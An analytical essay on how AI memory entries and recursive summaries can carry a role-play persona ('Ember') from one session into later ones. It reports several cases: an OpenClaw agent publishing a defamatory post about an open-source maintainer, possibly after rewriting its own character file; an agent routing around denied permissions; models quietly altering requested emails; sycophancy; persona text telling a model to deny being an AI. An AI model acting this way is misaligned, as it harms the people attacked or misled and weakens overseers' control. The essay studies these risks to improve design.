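Scrutiny also seems to decline over months of work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review code from AI agents and found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot and 3.8 for Devin. The reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which the paper takes as a sign of habit more than of growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly concludes that software practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Some users skip approval prompts entirely. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval.

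When the user must approve a single entry, the chance that it is saved is the chance that the product writes it times the chance that the user accepts it. If users accepted the Ember entry as often as Anthropic's testers accepted the dangerous command, approval would reduce the chance of carryover by 14%. At the 40% acceptance rate from the other experiment, approval would reduce it by 60%.

Neither rate applies directly to memory. Prompts about memory would be much rarer. The 65 people with memories in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 32 entries each after at least 90 days of use, whereas Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Memory entries are also written in plain sentences, and people do reject plain prose. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, though some of those rejections may only mean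 that the user wanted a change. Approving out of habit is therefore probably a smaller problem for memory than for commands.

However, the frame that the user shares with the model makes the user's review less reliable. Anyone who reads a dangerous command properly can see that it is dangerous, but someone who likes Ember will find the Ember entry accurate and harmless. We can't tell from the coding experiments how much this matters, because nobody in them was attached to the command.

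Refusing a proposed memory may not keep the idea out either. One person in *Let the Agent Do It?* denied several permission requests and watched the agent carry on by another route. Similarly, if the user declines "The assistant is Ember", the model could then propose "The user likes to talk over big decisions with Ember". A refusal is only useful if it covers the idea as well as the exact wording.

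### Delay, a separate writer and a stricter rule

With delayed approval, the product holds a proposed entry until the conversation has ended, then asks the user about it the next day or in a weekly list. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already delays the writing. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it skips active sessions and updates memory later in the background. Adding a delayed review would help only if the user sees the entry differently once the conversation with Ember is over. That seems likely after one odd evening and unlikely for someone with a seven-year attachment, but none of these studies tested it.

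By the next day the user has also forgotten some of the conversation, so the review has to show what happened. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends showing each entry's source conversation and dates, and separating the user's explicit statements from the system's interpretations. For Ember, the screen might read: "On Tuesday evening, you suggested the name Ember. The assistant wrote that it understands you best." A user could reasonably keep the name and delete the assistant's claim.

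Delay matters more for some entries than for others. If a deadline moves and the user opens a new conversation an hour later, an entry that is still being held is useless, but most users would lose very little by going a day without the line about Ember. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* wanted to be asked even later, when the companion was about to use a memory. The question about Ember would then appear next to the one about the job offer, and the user could judge whether the two are related. Users would also see more prompts, and so approve more of them out of habit.

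Having a separate model write the memories addresses the authorship problem. Cursor used a second model, which it called a sidecar, to monitor the conversation and extract memories from it. Such a model need not have Ember in its instructions or write in Ember's voice. But Cursor also let the main agent save memories itself when something important came up, so a persona shift could still carry over through those memories. A designer who wants the protection of a separate writer has to stop the main agent from saving memories.

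OpenAI came to rely on its background process to write memories, while Anthropic switched in August 2026 to saving them during the conversation. Anthropic's approach keeps memory up to date, but it also means that whichever character the model is playing at the time writes the memories.

A second model still has to read the transcript, which includes Ember's replies. Coding experiments by Ding and colleagues suggest that this matters, because a transcript of someone else's session was enough to shift the manner of many models. One way to avoid this is to show the second model only the user's messages. Dash and colleagues did something similar for a different purpose when they trained or prompted smaller open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory entries from the user's current and earlier messages. Two of the researchers rated about 78% of the entries from the trained version and 84% from the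 prompted one as highly similar to the real entries. This tested the wording of entries more than the choice of what to save, but it suggests that a model can often write memories without seeing the assistant's replies.

The method loses anything the user merely agreed to. "Yes, let's do the second one" can't be understood without the assistant's message, and a plan the two worked out together may be what the user most wants to keep. The method also doesn't fully remove Ember, because the user proposed the name. A careful writer would probably produce "The user called the assistant Ember", which attributes the name to the user and makes no claim about who understands whom.

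A product can apply a stricter rule to entries about the assistant than to entries about the user. Claude's memory already sorts topics into three tiers: saved freely, saved only if the user opts in, and never saved. A designer could put statements about the assistant's identity, feelings or bond with the user in the middle tier, with delayed approval for each. Users would then get few enough prompts to read them. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) describes a related precedent, a system whose persona is meant to develop. The system keeps the persona's memories of itself apart from its memories of each user, and treats both as evidence to weigh before the persona's current state changes.

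Sorting is the weak point, because a crude filter would let through a line about Ember that has the user as its grammatical subject. Letting users set the rule looks like a poor alternative. In the experiment on overreaching agents, people who wrote a permission policy in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided case by case. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but users choosing a rule in a settings menu would find it hard to foresee what a persona shift will look like.

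### The three Ember entries under each policy

The last row of the table combines the remedies. A separate model writes memory entries from the user's messages. The system saves ordinary entries immediately, with a notice, and holds any entries about the assistant until the next day.

| Write policy | The user may leave their job | The user likes warm, informal replies | The assistant is Ember, who understands the user best |
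|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes silently | Enters memory, perhaps with Ember's opinion of the job | Enters memory, whether the user asked for warmth or the model guessed | Enters memory if Ember thinks it important |
| Model writes and notifies | Enters memory; the user can correct the wording | Enters memory; the user has little reason to object | Stays unless the user objects that evening |
| Model proposes, user approves at once | Enters memory if the user responds | Enters memory if the user responds | Probably enters, with the user's agreement |
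| Only the user writes | Probably missing, since few users ask for such notes | Enters memory if the user thinks of it | Enters only if the user types it or asks Ember to write it |
| Combined remedies | Enters memory in neutral wording | Enters memory as a request from that evening | Waits for review, with each claim traced to its speaker |

The combined policy does best on both the job and Ember. It keeps the fact the next day's assistant needs and asks the user about the self-description at a calmer moment. However, it requires running a second model and loses details that only the assistant had put into words.

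The entry about warmth is saved under every policy, provided the user responds or thinks to ask. It should be saved, because the user did want warmer replies. A better writer can only make the entry more exact, such as by recording that the user asked for a warmer tone on Tuesday while talking about work. That wording gives the next day's assistant less reason to drop its cautions as well.

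## Deciding whether to store tone, relationships and self-descriptions

Rewriting the entry about warmth to be more exact makes sense only if tone belongs in memory. A stricter design would store only facts about the user and their work, leaving out tone, the relationship and the assistant itself. That would exclude the Ember entry, but also some things that users value highly.

### Five kinds of content

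Facts about the user cover circumstances, plans and opinions. If the assistant doesn't store them, the user will have to explain the job and the dispute again the next morning. But stored facts can bring back part of a persona shift if the assistant helped to produce them, as Ember may have done with the user's wish to resign.

Task preferences describe how the user wants work done, such as the length of a summary. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, describes a programmer who wanted to learn and had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant followed the rule, which delighted the programmer. A product that didn't store task preferences would lose this rule whenever a new conversation began. But "skip the caveats" is also a task preference, and storing it would preserve the change that made Ember's advice worse.

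Tone includes warmth, formality, humour and bluntness. If tone is left out of memory, users must ask for it again in each conversation, which is a nuisance for most people and a barrier for some. A person who struggles with idioms or long sentences may need plain wording to use the assistant at all. But storing a request for warm replies risks leading the assistant to write as Ember would.

Memory might store relationship framing, such as that the assistant is the user's Spanish tutor or that the user thinks of it as a friend. Without this record, the tutor would start every lesson unaware of the relationship. The record also gives the model a role, which affects what seems appropriate to write. A model writing as a close friend may bring up savings less readily than one writing as an adviser.

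Leaving out self-descriptions means that a character someone has developed over months is gone in the next conversation, but storing them gives the model that character directly.

### Whether the risk rises in that order

No experiment described here compares all five kinds. The separate studies support only parts of the ranking that seems natural, in which risk rises from facts about the user to self-descriptions.

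Facts about the user are riskier than their place at the bottom implies, at least when they include opinions. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated short conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. They then asked a model a related question and counted how often it switched from an answer it had got right without any context to the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier chat, and 41.2% of the time when it got only about 47 tokens of entries from Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

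Most of this is sycophancy rather than carryover, as with the student profiles that Jain and colleagues tested. But Bensal and colleagues came close to measuring carryover by varying whether the assistant in the earlier conversation supported or criticised the user's mistake. With the memory system Zep, later sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8% after a supportive assistant and 15.7% after a critical one. With MemOS, it was 43.7% and 31.0%. Memories of a conversation with an agreeable assistant can therefore make the assistant more agreeable in later conversations.

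Mem0 hardly passed on the assistant's attitude (43.7% and 42.1%), because it draws its entries from the user's side of the conversation. A designer would hope for this protection from a separate memory writer that sees only the user's messages. However, Mem0 also discarded the assistant's objections, and it was the most consistently sycophantic of the three systems.

None of this research isolates task preferences, and the evidence on tone is indirect. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal increased how close people felt to it by 0.76 on the study's measure, compared with 0.41 for competence. A stored tone could therefore help rebuild a relationship even when the product doesn't store the relationship itself. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found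 that warmer models were also more sycophantic, but its models became warm through training, and a note in memory may have a much smaller effect.

Self-descriptions have clearer effects on manner. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents used OpenClaw, software for running personal agents that work on their own for long periods. OpenClaw keeps each agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md. Five agents used the same model and differed only in this file. Their posts and comments averaged from 9 words, for an agent instructed to speak rarely, to 261 words, for one meant to explain things. Phrases of disagreement ranged from about 3 to 33 per 100 sentences. Changing the agents' operating rules and memory settings instead made less difference, with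 average lengths of 66 to 93 words.

The experiment had only one agent per file, and each session's prompt told the agent to follow its SOUL.md. The files were also written to contrast with one another, so a single line about Ember would probably have a weaker effect.

The order is plausible as a ranking of how directly an entry can restore a character, and the evidence is strongest for self-descriptions, at the top. It doesn't work as a ranking of harm at the bottom, because an opinion stored as a fact about the user can change advice a great deal. It is still a guess that relationship framing is riskier than tone, or that self-descriptions are riskier than relationship framing.

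### Systems that store a self-description by design

Some systems make a stored self-description a central feature. *MemGPT* (2023) introduced a design in which a model manages its own memory, and the company Letta now develops that design. According to Letta's *Memory Blocks*, the original version always kept two blocks of text in the context window. The "human" block described the user, and the "persona" block contained the agent's idea of itself, its personality traits and its guidelines for behaviour. The agent could edit both blocks.

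*AUGUSTUS* (2025) reproduces a prompt of this kind, in which the persona block guides how the model behaves and responds. The prompt describes the ability to edit memory as part of what makes the model a "sentient person". *MemGPT*'s persona text for one dialogue test tells the model to immerse itself completely in the role and never admit to being an AI.

An agent can use such a block for ordinary corrections. In the forum thread *How does memory work in Letta?*, a Letta agent says a team member corrected its account of the product, and it added the correction to a block that every later conversation would include. An agent could add a line about Ember in the same way.

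Letta also lets developers make a block read-only, so the agent can use it but not change it. Making the persona block read-only keeps a chosen character stable, because the agent can't rewrite it after one strange conversation. But users who want to change the agent's name or manner permanently then need some way to do it other than asking the agent.

By contrast, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* describes the agent's character file as "yours to evolve" and instructs the agent to update it as it learns who it is, and to tell the user about any change. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using the file for tone, opinions, humour and bluntness, and keeping operating rules in a separate file. Hermes, another agent, has a file of the same name at the start of its system prompt, and Nous Research's *Use SOUL.md with Hermes* advises against putting file paths or a project's coding conventions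 in it.

Keeping an agent's character in a separate file from the facts it stores lets its owner inspect or reset the character without losing the agent's knowledge of their work. In ChatGPT's or Claude's memory, by contrast, a line about Ember could be anywhere. But a separate file doesn't limit what the agent writes in it.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib. The agent's SOUL.md may have contributed. According to Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), the project requires any new code to involve a human who understands the changes. The agent, named MJ Rathbun, submitted a minor performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. Willison (2026) reports that the agent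 replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. When told of a comment on the agent's code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* adds that the operator apologised but did not explain why they had let the agent run for six days after the attack.

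The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which begins by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It instructs the agent to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, and to champion free speech. It prohibits being an "asshole" and leaking private information, but otherwise treats everything as "fair game". The default file that Wilson and colleagues used in the spring of 2026 instructed agents to ask before acting externally when in doubt, but Rathbun's file has no such instruction.

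Nobody has established who wrote the combative parts. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had entered the file. Shambaugh noticed that some lines contained spelling mistakes and sounded human, while others resembled AI writing, which might mean that the agent had edited its own character. Some of the AI-sounding lines may instead have come from a prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide, if it was already in circulation. Owners can paste in the prompt to make an agent rewrite its SOUL.md, and Rathbun's lines on strong opinions, mandatory brevity, swearing and "charm over cruelty" match it almost word for word. The lines about standing down and free speech aren't in it.

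On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which Shambaugh considers good evidence that it was running by itself. He thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the file and the agent added to it. But nobody can verify the operator's claims, and the published file could be made up.

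Wilson and colleagues cite the case as documented personality drift and denied their own agents write access to SOUL.md because of it. Calling it documented drift goes further than Shambaugh does. If the operator wrote the file, the agent was playing a character it had been given, perhaps carelessly. The case would resemble carryover, where a stance from one session becomes the starting point for the next, only if the agent wrote the combative lines itself.

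Even if the file is genuine, its influence is uncertain because the operator switched between models from several companies, and nobody has published a test of the same agent facing the same rejection with the default file. A dated history of edits to SOUL.md would at least have shown where "Don't stand down" came from.

### Arguments for and against

The most serious reason to store an assistant's character is probably that losing a familiar one can distress people. ChatGPT's default model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users under the hashtag #keep4o called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless", and that OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users. A user quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, was grieving because companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". *Please,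 don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes a similar reaction when Replika, a companion app, scaled back its romantic features.

Storing a persona might have helped, but it would not have prevented these losses entirely, because they came from changes to a model or a product. Some people in the Reddit community moved their companions to the new model by writing instructions and a style into a custom version of ChatGPT, while others found that the character did not carry over. If memory excluded all self-descriptions, these users would lose a tool they rely on.

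One objection is that the attachment itself may be the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Their distress shows how much they value a character, but not whether it is good for them. A designer who decides against storing Ember still has to consider how the user finds out. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who blamed the platform and thought the change was reversible could get stuck in long attempts to fix their companion. Closure was easier when users chose the ending themselves and it was clearly final. Dropping Ember overnight without notice could therefore leave the user trying to bring Ember back.

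Continuity and accessibility are weaker reasons for storing a persona, because other memory entries can usually provide them. A Spanish tutor can resume from a note on the last lesson, and a separate entry can record that a user needs short sentences, whatever persona the assistant adopts.

Respect for the user's choice is harder to dismiss, since the user did pick the name, but it only requires storing what the user chose. Yang similarly distinguishes the case of the programmer, who had authorised the rule against complete code, from other reports in which an assistant refused or altered what the user wanted based on its own reading of past exchanges.

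However, storing these things can make an assistant treat a temporary role as a lasting one. A parent who asks for a pirate's voice for one bedtime story may not want it when they later ask about taxes. Recording the date and occasion in the entry would solve this. It would suit the long-term role-player less well, because a character kept up for six or seven years is a lasting part of how that person uses the product. Even then, *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* warns that stale memory can make a persona more consistent but less able to change.

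Critics can also argue that closeness makes later disagreement harder. The results on warmth and sycophancy support this, but Yang found that shared history can have the opposite effect. Six models each spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive about removing a senior employee. The executive then asked for a message against the position the conversation had favoured. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied a usable message in 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. With no history, the five models Yang could test wrote every message, so the resistance came from the conversation.

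This doesn't quite answer the critics, because the history was a business discussion within one conversation and nobody claimed a bond. The resistance was also sometimes hidden. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 responses, the model wrote an email announcing a pause or a delay instead. Yang then tested the effect on people, using a scripted assistant. When participants asked for a letter cancelling an investment and the assistant wrote one suspending it, 75% sent the letter, including 11 people who still said they wanted to cancel.

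A stored relationship could therefore do harm by leading the assistant to resist the user as well as flatter them. Suppose the user decides to stay in the job after all and asks for a friendly email to the manager. An assistant whose memory describes a user desperate to leave might write an email that leaves resignation open as a possibility, and the user might send it.

### Rewriting an entry

Most of these objections concern the claims in an entry, and those claims can often be removed without losing the user's preference. It helps to record the source and date of each statement, the purpose of the entry and when the entry expires.

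The source matters because entries tend to merge the user's beliefs with the assistant's replies. Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, which had a sycophancy rate of 41.0% on moral questions in this comparison. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5% but slightly worsened recall on a separate test. Including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced it to 20.3%, but the method was crude and often recorded the mistake and its correction as one muddled user opinion. Prose summaries that kept the speakers apart reduced it to 12.8% and gave slightly better recall than Mem0's usual entries.

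Some memory systems already have a place for this information. *MemOS* (2025), for example, describes an interface for annotating where a memory came from. The annotation can affect the answer only if the product passes it to the model along with the memory.

Adding a date to a memory entry makes it describe an event rather than a continuing state. Fraile Navarro distinguishes an identity that is represented in the context from one that the model enacts. In one test without Paul's persona in the system prompt, all ten agents chatted normally but identified themselves as Claude when asked. Rewriting the Ember entry is meant to have the same effect, so that the model has information about the persona without enacting it. However, the information about Paul was in the conversation history. For an entry in the system prompt, the effect would depend more on the wording.

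The model can use an entry's purpose to judge when the entry is useful. *Before Bringing It Up* tested a procedure in which the model reconsiders memories before using them. One user had been anxious about an exam for two weeks, but it had gone well and the user wanted to celebrate. The procedure kept a general acknowledgement of the recent tension and left out the specific worries. It could also leave out too much. When a user mentioned losing sleep over "that thing", the model asked what the user meant without suggesting either of the two worries in memory, and both judges preferred the reply made without the procedure. A purpose should therefore encourage relevant uses as well as rule out irrelevant ones.

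Expiry can depend on an event, such as the end of the exam, or on a period without use. With all four additions, the Ember evening might produce these entries:

- On Tuesday, the user said they might leave their job after a dispute at work. The assistant had heard only the user's side and raised the question of savings. Use this for questions about work or money. Delete it once the user has decided.
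- On Tuesday, while talking about work, the user asked for warmer replies. This applies to wording and not to which risks or other views to mention. Replace it when the user asks for a different tone.
- On Tuesday, the user suggested the name Ember for the assistant. Answer to the name if the user uses it. Delete this after three months without use.

The job entry now includes the cautions Ember gave early in the evening, before it stopped. A separate writer that saw only the user's messages could not have included them. For opinions and decisions, it seems better to let the writer read both sides of the conversation and label each statement, even though this exposes it to Ember's replies. The writer can keep the assistant's facts and cautions and leave out its claims about itself or its bond with the user. Rewording the entry can't show how much of the wish to resign came from Ember, but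 it at least gives the next day's assistant a reason to ask.

The warmth entry has no fixed end date, because a user who depends on a certain tone should not have to keep renewing it. If the preference was only inferred, the entry should be labeled as an inference and given an early end date. The line about risks and other views is the important addition, but it makes the entry longer, so a product with hundreds of entries should probably put that rule in its general instructions instead.

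The new Ember entry keeps only the name. A plain question about a job offer doesn't mention Ember, so the entry gives the assistant no reason to resume the character.

The same rules can preserve a whole persona for someone who wants one. The role-player's entry could describe the character in full, record that the user has written with it for years, and reserve the character for scenes that the user starts, with no expiry. When the role-player asks about a tax form, the assistant would then treat the character only as a fact about the user's hobby.

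## Summarising conversations without rewriting the assistant's character

A carefully worded memory entry can lose its dates and attributions when a model rewrites it. A model may never rewrite entries kept in a list, but it routinely rewrites a running memory summary, and each time it may turn something the assistant did one evening into a description of the assistant's character.

### How a model makes and remakes a summary

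A model selects what seems to matter in the latest conversation, compresses it into a few sentences and merges those with the old summary. The product then replaces the old summary with the new one. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, wrote an early version of this loop as a formula:

Mᵢ = LLM(Sᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁, P)

Here Sᵢ is the latest session, Mᵢ₋₁ is the old summary, P is the instructions and Mᵢ is the new summary. Earlier sessions don't appear in the formula, so if the user chats every day, anything Friday's summary contains about Tuesday evening has passed through Wednesday's and Thursday's summaries.

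The instructions told the model to track "key personality information for both the user and the bot" in no more than 20 sentences. That suited the test data, in which the bot had its own tastes and life. In one summary, for example, the bot had recently joined a gym. If the same instructions were used for a general assistant, the summary would probably include Ember.

Wang and colleagues checked the final summaries of 100 conversations by hand. Fabricated facts accounted for 2.7% of the content, wrong relationships between facts for 3.2% and missing details for 3.9%, which they considered acceptable. The models date from 2023, and each conversation had only five sessions. The check covered only facts and had no category for summaries that presented a role as the bot's identity, because the bot's tastes counted as real in this data.

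### From playing Ember to being Ember

Suppose that the user had made the game explicit: "Tonight, pretend you're Ember, an old friend who knows me better than anyone." An accurate note would say that on Tuesday the user asked the assistant to play Ember. The summary could lose that meaning in stages:

- **Selection:** "On Tuesday, the assistant, as Ember, said it knows the user better than anyone." The request to pretend came once, at the start, while the claim came up all evening, so the model kept the claim.
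- **Compression:** "Ember knows the user better than anyone." The date and the speaker have disappeared.
- **Merging:** "The user may leave their job and relies on Ember, the assistant who knows them best." The model has joined two notes and added a reliance that neither mentioned.
- **Replacement:** The product discards the older wording, so the next rewrite starts from the merged sentence.

Each version is an acceptable paraphrase of the one before. Researchers have tested for several of these losses, though with facts, preferences and instructions rather than personas.

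Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether memories preserve who said what. They built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. In each pair, the user stated something directly in one history, while in the other the same statement came only from another source, such as a tool or an assistant's suggestion that the user never took up. They then had seven models write memories under each of seven sets of instructions, most adapted from real memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some statements gained authority that their source didn't have, as when an assistant's suggestion was recorded as the user's decision. The other combination avoided the error only by storing none of these statements.

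On average, the models stored 26.0% of the statements that the user had not made. They gave too much authority to 17.8% of all such statements, or about two thirds of those they stored. The share given too much authority ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an assistant says "I understand you best", the user may never have endorsed that statement either.

Summarising can also remove doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that someone named Alice had become an administrator. Both stored it as an established fact in all ten trials, while a system that kept the original words never did.

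A summary that drops the date often changes the tense too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) explains that a finding in the past tense refers to a particular sample, and that putting it in the present tense makes it broader. Changing "played Ember" to "is Ember" broadens the claim in much the same way. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examines a real memory write in which the history described a woman who hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social network. In the stored version, she was actively building the academy with that network's support.

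*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that memory systems often strip out personal context and store a preference as a general directive. For example, a request for warmth while talking about work could be stored as "Be warm".

The fictional frame, which matters most for Ember, has had less attention. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users over time, forbids storing the literal content of jokes, sarcasm and metaphor, so an agent must not store "my boss is a vampire" as a fact about the boss. A designer could extend this rule to role-play, but it would be harder to apply. Ember's replies are earnest and plausible, unlike the claim about the vampire, and a passage from the middle of the evening may contain no sign that anyone is pretending.

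The model may also lose track of which words were its own. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that they recognised their own output almost perfectly when the task made few demands on memory. After a delay, they did somewhat better on text from outside than on their own. A transcript labels each speaker, which should help with the first summary, but later rewrites work from prose that may not have those labels.

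### When summarising weakens a shift

A two-sentence summary leaves out Ember's voice and the dozens of replies that omit the cautions. If both sentences are about the job, the summary may leave out Ember altogether.

It probably helps if the user says that the game is over. In another test by Kwon, Alice really had been an administrator but no longer was. When the session included the correction, both products recorded her new role, and an agent using that memory did not wrongly approve any of her access requests. When the change happened outside the session, both products kept the old role as a current fact, and the agent wrongly approved about 70% of requests. Bensal and colleagues found a similar effect with mistaken moral beliefs. When the assistant had objected to the belief, later sycophancy with Mem0 was 42.1% if the user held firm and 6.9% if the user accepted the correction. A message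 such as "Thanks, you can stop being Ember now" would therefore give the summary something useful to record, but most people close the window without sending one.

The closest measurement of persona itself is still from Ding and colleagues, who found that the average persona shift fell by 0.03 points when coding sessions were compacted. They had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 points as equivalent to none. But the average shift before compaction was only about 0.17 points, so the observed fall was nearly a fifth of it, and the margin would have allowed a fall of almost half. The result is therefore good evidence that compaction does not reliably reset the shift, but much weaker evidence that the shift does not partly fade.

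### Rewriting the rewrite

A single summary may do little damage, but some products rewrite their summaries every day. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through chains of 50 steps, where a model worked from the previous output at each step. They tested six models on 20 starting texts and three tasks: rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it or continuing it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

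The effect of a single step often didn't predict the effect of the whole chain. Reading difficulty, for example, changed little in one pass but dramatically over many. Texts with different starting values also tended to move towards a common value, which the paper calls an attractor. This tendency was strongest when the model continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one. The direction of change depended on the model, with texts becoming shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini.

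These results concern style and tone, and summarising is not quite the same as any of the three tasks, but they still support using narrow instructions. "Record what the user said about their job" leaves less room for invention than "describe how your relationship with the user is developing". *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly used chains of translations, also found that restrictive prompts and a lower temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) reduced distortion, though neither prevented it.

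The experiments don't show how repeated summarising would affect a persona. The persona could drift back towards the ordinary assistant. When the agents in Fraile Navarro's experiment stopped speaking as Paul, they reverted to the model's trained identity, Claude. But those agents were answering messages, and a model writing a summary doesn't have to speak as anyone. It could leave the Ember sentence unchanged for months or make it stronger. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an invented example of a mild preference that intensifies with each rewrite.

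Liu and Zhao followed actual memories through repeated extraction and merging. They counted time errors and status errors, such as recording a plan as something that had happened. With the model Gemma, time errors rose from 8.4% at first extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round, and status errors rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen, both error rates ended above 90%. Other things changed between rounds, including which memories were in the sample, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. The memories were facts about people's lives, but recording an assistant's role as its identity is also a status error.

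Rewriting can also destroy most of a memory in one step. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that kept notes on how to complete tasks in simulated apps and rewrote all of them after each task. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. After the next rewrite, the notes were 122 tokens long and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes. They call this context collapse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a newer model, GPT-5.4, could solve all 19 puzzles in one test without memory, but its accuracy fell as it repeatedly consolidated its notes, even though it had the correct solutions to work from.

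Both results concern skill at tasks. A collapse might delete the Ember persona along with everything else, or it might leave a hundred words in which Ember takes up a larger share than before, because it is the most distinctive thing about this user's chats. Either way, the user would probably lose the details of the job dispute.

### How a shift could build up

A simple model shows why the amount that survives each rewrite matters so much. Suppose that each session adds u points of persona shift, on some scale, and that the summary carries a fraction r of the total into the next session. Then:

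level after this session = r × level after the last session + u

After many sessions the level settles at the point where each session adds exactly as much as the summary removes, which is u/(1 − r). With u = 5, the levels are:

| Sessions | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 32.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 43.9 |
| Limit | 10 | 50 |

Carryover is the part of the shift already present when a session begins. In the long run it is 5 points at r = 0.5 and 45 points at r = 0.9. If the evenings with Ember stop, the shift halves every session at r = 0.5 and about every seven sessions at r = 0.9.

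The model assumes that one number can describe a shift, that each session adds the same amount, that each rewrite keeps the same fraction, and that the summary is the only route from one session to the next. If instead only every fifth session involves Ember and the rest add nothing, the peak is about 5 points at r = 0.5 and 12 at r = 0.9, so occasional role-play is much less of a concern than a nightly habit.

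Self-reinforcement has the opposite effect. Suppose that each session adds its usual 5 points plus a tenth of the shift it started with, because an assistant that begins as Ember draws the user further in. At r = 0.5, the limit rises only from 10 to about 11. At r = 0.9, it rises from 50 to 500, so on any real scale the shift would reach its maximum.

The value of r for a persona in a commercial assistant is unclear. Taken at face value, the averages from Ding and colleagues imply about 0.8 for one compaction, but that figure deserves little weight because their judges disagreed even about the direction of the average shift.

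Perez and colleagues used an equation of the same form to locate their attractors. Their constant term comes from the model's own rewriting, since nothing new enters the chain. Similarly, a summary writer that tends to exaggerate closeness slightly would add to the shift at every rewrite, even after a session about spreadsheets.

Lowering r for the whole summary would make Ember fade, but the assistant would also forget the job dispute within days. A designer would prefer a low r for claims about the assistant and a high r for facts about the user, which requires the summary to keep the two separate.

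### Rebuilding from the original chats

One way to stop errors from compounding is to ignore the old summary and write each new one from the original chats. Each sentence is then only one rewrite away from its source, and the request to pretend is available every time. The product must keep the chats and record which ones support each sentence. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores raw sources separately from the memory distilled from them, and gives each item an origin, a fixed creation time and a pointer to its evidence. The paper's comparison with other systems lists the provenance of Mem0's memories as "lost on update".

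Rebuilding the summary from the full archive takes more computation as the user's history grows. It also prevents useful forgetting, because each rebuild includes the whole evening with Ember, which a recursive summary might have dropped by the weekend. Nor can rebuilding fully separate the sessions. If memory brought Ember into Wednesday's chat, that chat would become further evidence for Ember in the next rebuild.

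Updating separate items takes less compute than rewriting the whole summary. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built to prevent context collapse, a model proposes small additions and ordinary code merges them, so the text of untouched items stays the same. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) reports that matching new facts to old ones by fixed rules lost 4.7% of the information in its tests, while leaving updates to a small language model lost 31% with one model and 52% with another. But this approach also preserves bad items, such as "The assistant is Ember".

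### Fixed fields and mandatory attribution

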